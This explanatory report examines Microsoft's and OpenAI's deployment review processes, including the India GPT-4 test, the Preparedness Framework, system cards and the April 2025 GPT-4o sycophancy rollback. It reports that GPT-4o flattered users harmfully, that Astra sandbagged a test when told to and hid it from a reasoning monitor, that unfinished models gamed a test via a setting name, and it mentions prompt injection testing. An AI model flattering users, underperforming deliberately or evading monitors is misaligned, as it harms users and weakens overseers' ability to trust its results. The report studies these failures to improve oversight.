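An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, such as finding a file, writing an email about it and sending it. More than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar systems. The summary in Microsoft's report applies this figure to all generative AI releases, but the more detailed passages apply it to Sensitive Uses. Microsoft acknowledges that a one-time assessment of a single model works less well for agents, because the risk also depends on their tools, permissions and memory.

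Microsoft rewrote the Standard partly for this reason. Core requirements now apply to every model, platform or application, and scenario requirements apply only to certain cases, such as agents or the most capable models. Microsoft can therefore add rules for a new danger without rewriting the rest. A new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses itself or offers on its websites.

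Teams that build agents now also have to consider dangers such as an agent misusing a tool or gaining extra permissions, or an attacker planting false information in its memory. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods.

Copilot Cowork is an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, so it needed a Sensitive Use review. Its team tested whether it would obey hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document. They limited the agent to files the user could already open, and required it to get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission in the original request. Microsoft released Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks but gives no scores, so readers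 can't judge how much risk remained.

Reviews can also miss faults in the systems around Copilot. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the main audit log recording it. Companies use this log to investigate break-ins. A second logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault.

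### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has also relied on models from OpenAI, in which it is a major investor. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models. The board is separate from OpenAI's own body for reviewing severe risks. Microsoft (2023) wrote in a submission for the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit that the board's processes began in 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft wrote that several models had gone through this review, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

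The dispute over the board concerns a test that came before the February 2023 launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which some users found hostile. Fortune (2023) then described a complaint from November 2022, in which a user named Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney "became rude". Microsoft said in a statement to the news site Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models" (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

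Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a more serious account to the New York Times in June 2024, in an article the NZ Herald republished. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

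Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with approval from a predecessor of the board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. It also summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which found that the test had bypassed the board and that OpenAI had advised against it.

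The confirmation contradicts Shaw's denial and makes the rest of Kokotajlo's account more credible. Shaw may still have been right about the approval in early 2023, but that approval could not have covered a test on real users the year before.

OpenAI's directors were also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey, states that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell them about the test in India. Altman also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the Indian test was among the warning signs that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

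### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

Another dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Former OpenAI leaders testified about the dispute in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's suit against the company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the board, AI Directory reported. Tasha McCauley, a former director, also accused Altman of misrepresenting the legal department's position and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms.

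Musk's lawyer went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct if the allegation were true. His testimony isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

Musk sued over OpenAI's change from a charity to a for-profit company, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* explains. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but that doesn't settle the argument about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati and McCauley were both critical of Altman, which is a reason for some caution, but their accounts of the supposed legal clearance are similar.

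Deciding that a model needs no review can matter as much as reviewing it. If the companies had required a signed note for every exemption, naming the lawyer and giving the reasons, Murati could have checked Altman's statement against the note.

### Products that nobody submits

The joint board had thresholds and a procedure, but it relied on someone to submit the model for review. According to Kokotajlo, Microsoft did not do so, and the board failed to act when it found out. A longer form would not have fixed either problem, because fixing them requires a way to detect unapproved tests and a board willing and able to stop them.

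The Responsible AI Standard has a similar weakness because product teams start the assessment, describe their own intended uses and report their own Sensitive Uses. Software now selects the requirements, but it relies on an employee's answers, so one wrong answer could result in less demanding requirements for a risky product.

Microsoft responds that it no longer relies only on what teams report. Its 2026 report describes quality checks on how employees classify risk, inventories of the company's models and services, and central tools that show managers which steps are incomplete. Experts embedded in each division help teams prepare for review. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, so employees can use it to report an unapproved test.

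Most of these measures came after the test in India, so that test is weak evidence of how the current process would perform. The measures are an improvement, but a dashboard can show an unfinished form only if someone has entered the product. Microsoft would have a stronger control if the servers that run its products rejected any model without a valid approval. One Microsoft team already does something similar on a small scale. It runs automated tests on the chatbot that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, and halts deployment if the results are too poor. For everything else, auditors could check a random sample of live products for approvals, which would also show how often teams skip the review.

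## OpenAI: system cards and the review of severe risks

OpenAI also has its own review of severe risks, separate from the board it shares with Microsoft. In an overview of its safety process, OpenAI (2025) lists three bodies by their initials: SAG, SSC and DSB. SAG is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders who examine test results and safeguards before a launch. SSC is the Safety and Security Committee of the company's board of directors, and DSB is presumably the joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for this review, and OpenAI publishes the outcome in a system card.

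### How the system card became a template

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. The card described dangers and red teaming, but OpenAI did not yet have capability thresholds to rate the model against. It released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The 2024 GPT-4o card included a scorecard that rated the model from low to critical in each of the framework's risk categories. This made the card more standardized, because OpenAI would have to rate its next model in the same categories.

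Version 2 of the framework removed the low and medium levels in April 2025 because OpenAI had found that they did not affect its decisions. A day later, OpenAI (2025) published the first card under the new rules, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. According to the card, the Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any category.

The 2026 cards cover much more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a 7 October update on two models, includes the sections below. The descriptions come from the matching sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month earlier for a more capable model.

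| Section | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Model data and training | The kinds of data and the training method, in general terms |
| Safe completions | Responses to difficult requests based on real use, with separate tests for users under 18 |
| Vision | Responses to forbidden requests that combine text and pictures |
| Robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks and to hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads |
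| Health | Answers to medical questions, and long simulated conversations about mental health |
| Hallucinations | Errors in conversations where users had caught earlier models making mistakes |
| Alignment | Whether the model obeys restrictions and admits when it could not do something |

In the Astra card, most results under these headings compare the new model with its predecessor. Readers can see that Astra improved, but usually not which score would have stopped the launch. The tests of severe risks do have thresholds. They come late in the Astra card, after a long section on monitoring, but near the front of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which is more convenient for readers who want to know why OpenAI released the model.

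The headings in OpenAI's system cards change less often than the tests under them. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so the set no longer showed small changes in safety. It later built harder tests from cases that its models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, so readers can't tell whether the models have become safer simply by comparing scores across several years of cards.

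### Which risks the framework covers

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It currently tracks three categories of dangerous ability closely. A category qualifies if OpenAI can measure the ability and the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

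| Category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
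| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI may release a model that reaches High if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A later complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was based on this rule.

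In version 1, a model was Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Version 2 dropped persuasion from the tracked categories because OpenAI judged that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company now handles it through usage policies and its behaviour specification, the Model Spec. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced by the change, and in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he agreed that society would have to deal with part of the problem but thought OpenAI still had to do its share. The narrow definition of severe harm also made this review unlikely to catch everyday faults such as the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

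### From test scores to a launch

The review applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents that are much more capable than earlier ones, even if only OpenAI staff will use them, and to changes that make an earlier report out of date, such as publishing a model's weights. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

Staff begin with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. They try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use its strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI published these results for Astra on the four tests it uses for the High threshold in biology:

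| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds come from experts' scores on the same questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This matters most in the third row, where Astra answered the equivalent of 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined another 16, so it passed the threshold only because refusals counted as correct. Three of the four results were above their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High.

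The rating depends only partly on the scores. The Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report and may either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. Staff have to consider both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own. To address malicious use, staff can argue that the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

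The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest changes. It can't block the launch; the final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person they designate. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, and it may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require either to approve a launch beforehand.

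Sign-off therefore rests with the chief executive, who probably has the most reason to want the launch. Recording the group's advice still makes it harder to ignore, and employees can request a summary. Under the framework, only the board could overrule a determined chief executive, and it must learn of a problem in time to do so. In the disputes over the joint board with Microsoft, Altman's directors didn't always learn of problems in time.

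The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

### ChatGPT agent: a High rating without proof

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which belongs to the same family as o3. It could do multi-step research, operate a web browser, run code and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. Only three months earlier, the Safety Advisory Group had found o3 below the High threshold in biology. In June, OpenAI had announced that its models were approaching that threshold.

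OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the launch as High, which it called a precautionary approach.

Definitive evidence would be hard to get. The most direct test, comparing how far novices get in harmless laboratory work with and without the model, is slow and expensive. OpenAI relied mainly on proxy tests, which at the time covered five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. They measured how much useful information a model gave and whether it could use tools, for instance to order materials online. An agent that controls a browser could plausibly help more with such orders than an ordinary chatbot, though OpenAI didn't attribute the decision to any particular ability in its announcement.

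The framework gave OpenAI good grounds for acting early. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Under the framework, staff should also start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has made a formal finding. A rating that was too cautious would also do much less harm than one that was too relaxed, because it would lead to needless refusals for some biologists, while OpenAI could not take back help it had already given to an attacker.

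The rating triggered two sets of requirements. To protect the model's weights from theft, OpenAI had to meet its High security standard, which includes strict limits on staff access, logs of that access and outside audits. Before the launch, it also needed safeguards against misuse that met the High standard. The framework's examples include training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitors that block dangerous requests and answers, human investigators, bans, and identity checks. Because these are only examples, the rating alone doesn't show which safeguards a product has.

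OpenAI later explained that its biological safeguards, which include refusals, blocks and bans, are meant to make persistent probing difficult. The company worries less about a single bad answer that gets past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

The High rating, at first exceptional, soon became routine. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Astra's biology rating was still precautionary in September 2026, and OpenAI wrote that laboratory studies might change it. Caution at this level causes the company fairly little disruption, since a High rating adds safeguards without preventing a launch, while a Critical rating can interrupt a model's development.

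### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Another reason for concern was a recent incident in which OpenAI models other than Astra exploited Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

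OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and rated it Critical in cybersecurity. In one test, experts gave Astra a web browser's source code and a goal, but no ideas about how to attack the browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It also broke the defences of an operating system's core within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, up from 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI again seems to have chosen the more cautious reading.

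It is less clear whether OpenAI then followed its own framework. Version 2 describes safeguards for a High standard but not for a Critical one, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework, but version 2 still appears to be the latest in early December. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. Whether this counts as halting development depends on whether those controls meet a Critical standard, which version 2 does not define. The pauses were real and set OpenAI back, but it had to work out much of its response after the warning came.

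In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices fit new Californian and European rules, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new document has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

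### Addenda and cards that refer back

OpenAI releases models too often to write every card from scratch. It published two addenda to the o3 card, one for the coding agent Codex and one for Operator, which uses a web browser. The December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards.

This saves OpenAI's staff from rewriting descriptions and repeating tests of safeguards that haven't changed. It also helps readers who already know the earlier cards. But a bank that wants to know which filters protect GPT-5.2 must read the GPT-5 card from August, the GPT-5.1 addendum from November and the December update, then work out which exceptions the word "largely" covers. A short table of the safeguards OpenAI kept, changed or removed would spare readers this work.

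The documentation for GPT-6 Luna is harder to follow. OpenAI first documented the model on 22 September 2026 in an appendix to the Astra card, then published the October update. *Deployment safety*, the website that collects OpenAI's cards, also lists an addendum for Luna dated 29 October. The site makes the documents easier to find, but the reader still has to combine them. Related models can also appear under unexpected titles. For example, the document for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the Astra card.

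Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after launch because it had set up the test wrongly. In the same month, it added warnings about how far its alignment results apply in other settings. OpenAI records these changes in a dated log at the top of the card, which is good practice. The card's comparison tables include older models, and OpenAI may have tested later versions of these than the ones it first released. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may therefore differ from the one in Sol's own card.

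OpenAI sometimes publishes a first system card before a model's general release. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June, when the company gave a small group of partners access at the US government's request. The full card followed on 9 July.

### Criticism of the tests, thresholds and wording

OpenAI chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and writes the card. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI replaced two of its three earlier tests for the Critical threshold in biology and added three new ones. It called the new thresholds preliminary and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

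OpenAI had a good reason to retire at least one of the old tests, which required models to pick the one protein design out of five that would bind to a target, without being told that only one was right. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting, which contained the phrase "single_true". The change of tests didn't affect Astra's rating, because Astra scored below the thresholds on both the old and the new ones. But if a model scored near a threshold, a company could replace an inconvenient test just before a launch, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was scientific.

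The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 to be more sensibly structured than version 1 and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection seems right about the phrase "sufficiently minimize", since a filter that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% could both meet it if the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive are satisfied. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said version 2 had stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The framework does require evidence for each safeguard, but it leaves the required level of assurance to be set case by case.

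Others want more detail in OpenAI's system cards. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called that model's card a light read and said it left out much that Anthropic, a rival developer, includes in its own cards.

OpenAI has mostly responded to criticism by publishing more. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that the company launched amid claims that it wasn't taking safety seriously. OpenAI continually reports results on the hub, whereas a system card describes them at launch. This addresses the complaint about outdated scores, but OpenAI still chooses what to measure.

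The company also publishes results that reflect badly on its models. Its staff told Astra to do worse on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This is a serious weakness in a process that depends on test scores, although Astra did this only when told to.

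Outside testing is a better answer to the criticism that OpenAI assesses its own models. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes using outside testers for GPT-4o and o1, and the Astra card contains findings from four outside organisations. Under the Preparedness Framework, though, OpenAI decides whether a launch needs outside tests, and promises them only "when available and feasible". The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but could not finish testing the model as an agent before the launch.

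## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a review that missed flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, but had to withdraw the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. Unlike Microsoft's test in India, which reportedly bypassed a review, this update went through OpenAI's normal checks, and the company released it because most of the results looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the fullest account. It explains the process in unusual detail but gives no test scores, so outsiders cannot check some of its claims.

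### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which is quick because it doesn't require changing the model's weights. But a new prompt has less effect than retraining, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On Monday 28 April staff began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

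By then users had posted many examples. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US agencies, collects some of them. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". It said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about another user, who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

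Such examples don't show how often the model behaved this way, and at least one came from a person trying to provoke it. But OpenAI confirmed the general pattern and wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from 29 April. With that many users, even a rare fault can affect many people in a weekend.

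### The checks and what they could stop

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, so this release was routine. Its checks included offline evaluations, in which staff score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts before any user sees the model. They also included a small A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

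| Check | What it covered | Could it stop a launch? | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Not formally | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in use | Not formally | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also questions about suicide and health | Yes | No failure reported |
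| Hallucination and deception tests | False or misleading answers | Mostly not; they tracked progress | Not reported |
| Severe-risk tests | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Yes, for potentially frontier models | Not reported |
| Red teaming | Known harms and new risks | Yes, for frontier models and risky new products | Not reported |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Not formally | Users liked the model |

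The tests that could block a launch mostly checked how the model responded to users who wanted to hurt someone else. But flattery mainly harms the user who receives it, and someone with a bad business idea isn't malicious. A model that refused every request for a weapon could therefore pass even if it encouraged a user to stop taking medication, unless one of the health questions covered that case.

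None of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. A complete release form would not have revealed the problem, because its answers would have been accurate and the model would have passed every test that had a pass mark. More signatures wouldn't have helped unless a signer had thought to ask about flattery. The invented power-tool company at least had a line for missing safety warnings, though no answer there could stop its release, while OpenAI had only a few testers' remarks about how the model felt.

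### How the model learned to flatter

After its initial training on text, a chat model learns from examples of good answers and then goes through reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

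The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a small change in the weights can matter. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

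| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank answer at 30% and the flattering one at 40%. Real training is much messier, but the example suggests why OpenAI's earlier tests may have missed the problem. Staff tested each candidate change separately and then combined the good ones into one model. Several changes could each shift the balance too little to have a visible effect, but together tip it towards flattery.

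The other changes included fresher training data and better use of memory, which is what ChatGPT remembers about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't explain how fresher data might have contributed. The company called this an early assessment, and its account includes no results from retraining the model without each change, which would have been the most direct way to measure each one's effect.

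A Georgetown Law briefing mentions two other possible causes. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's 2 May account does not mention this. The briefing also connects the failure to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to a Financial Times report of shorter safety testing. The departures and shorter testing may have contributed, but the briefing offers no evidence that a larger team or more time would have led OpenAI to test for flattery.

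### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI had good offline scores, a favourable A/B test and some uneasy testers. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing. The testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI went ahead because users had liked the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

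The decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Whenever an update changes a model's personality, some experienced testers will dislike the new tone, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. User data can also correct the opposite mistake, where a few employees with strong tastes block an update that would help most people.

But the numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so the model should have done well whether or not its advice was good. The testers were judging it by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than they would get in a simple count of good and bad results. Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting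 automated tests and A/B results over the spot checks. He still welcomed the account and compared it to a good report on a computer outage.

OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed, though it presents the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it because of subjective remarks alone. The testers could have collected the answers that bothered them, written a hundred similar prompts and compared the old and new versions. If the flattery was as obvious as users found it that weekend, this test would probably have revealed it and given managers a number to weigh against the A/B result.

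It also isn't clear who made the decision. OpenAI writes only that "we decided to launch the model", and Georgetown Law's open questions include what the approval process was and who was accountable. The chief executive has the final say on severe risks, but OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized".

### A written principle without a test

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against flattery when the GPT-4o update came out in April 2025. Under a February 2025 revision, models were supposed to act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*.

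The reward signals partly reflected whether answers followed the Model Spec, and the designers who did the spot checks knew the Spec well. But other signals could outweigh it in training, and managers could overrule the designers. OpenAI had extensive tests for some of the Spec's principles, such as which instructions take priority and how to protect privacy, but it had no release test for the rule on sycophancy.

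Parts of the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy are fairly easy to test. For example, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester can ask whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, ask again after adding "I'm sure it's fine", and count how often the answer changes. OpenAI could have started with the public datasets for testing sycophancy that Georgetown Law points to. Feedback on a business plan is harder to score because some plans deserve praise, so the test would need plans whose faults experts had identified in advance.

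A release form could expose such gaps by listing each principle beside its test. In April 2025, the entry beside "don't be sycophantic" would have been blank, and someone would have had to write a test or knowingly accept the risk.

### Promises and later releases

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or testers' judgement. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, improve its other evaluations, try an "alpha" phase with volunteers before some launches, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

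The sycophancy test appeared in the GPT-5 card that August. On fixed prompts that resembled real conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests of the chat model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o. The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the published test used the same scoring method, the model may partly have learned to get good scores rather than to be less sycophantic, which is similar to what went wrong with the thumbs signal.

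Other behaviour tests took longer. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before it had tests for emotional reliance or for conversations in which a user shows signs of psychosis or mania. It had acknowledged in the launch card that it was still working on such measures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from 27 October, has the results of new tests that the company also ran on the August version of ChatGPT's default model:

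| Share of answers within OpenAI's policy | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The August figures come from tests that, like OpenAI's other harder ones, use known failures, so the very poor results are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. This choice of cases also exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the tests capture fixes to the old model's known mistakes but miss mistakes nobody has found yet. Even so, OpenAI had again released a model before it could measure an important part of the model's behaviour.

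These tests then became part of the review before each release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Instant model did slightly worse than its predecessor on both mental health and emotional reliance. Early A/B measurements suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate. That may have been sensible, since the declines were small and the model still did better than the August version. But OpenAI gave no score that would have stopped the launch, so it is hard to tell whether, or at what point, poor behaviour would block a release.

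A similar conflict arose over a ChatGPT update in August 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers during its online tests, so it launched the update and said it would keep monitoring. This evidence was better than what it relied on in 2025, because the online tests now count bad answers as well as recording what users like. But a small A/B test is poor at detecting rare harms, so a reassuring online result can't cancel out a bad result on hard cases. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly and a new model doubles that rate. In a test of 20,000 conversations, the expected number of bad ones would rise from two to four, but there would still be about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer.

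OpenAI has also made its offline tests more realistic. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it removed identifying details from real conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. This method can estimate how often a fault would occur in normal use without exposing users to it. It might have caught the April flattery, but only if sycophancy had been one of the labels.

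The record on the other promises is mixed. Incremental updates now often get their own published cards, and the August 2026 card came out on the day of the release, but the October 2025 results appeared 24 days after OpenAI deployed the new version. The GPT-5.1 addendum describes offline and A/B tests but no alpha phase with volunteers. Neither the addendum nor OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on sycophancy, although the Astra card includes a long list of behaviour tests. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test privately, but readers can't follow the score from one model to the next.

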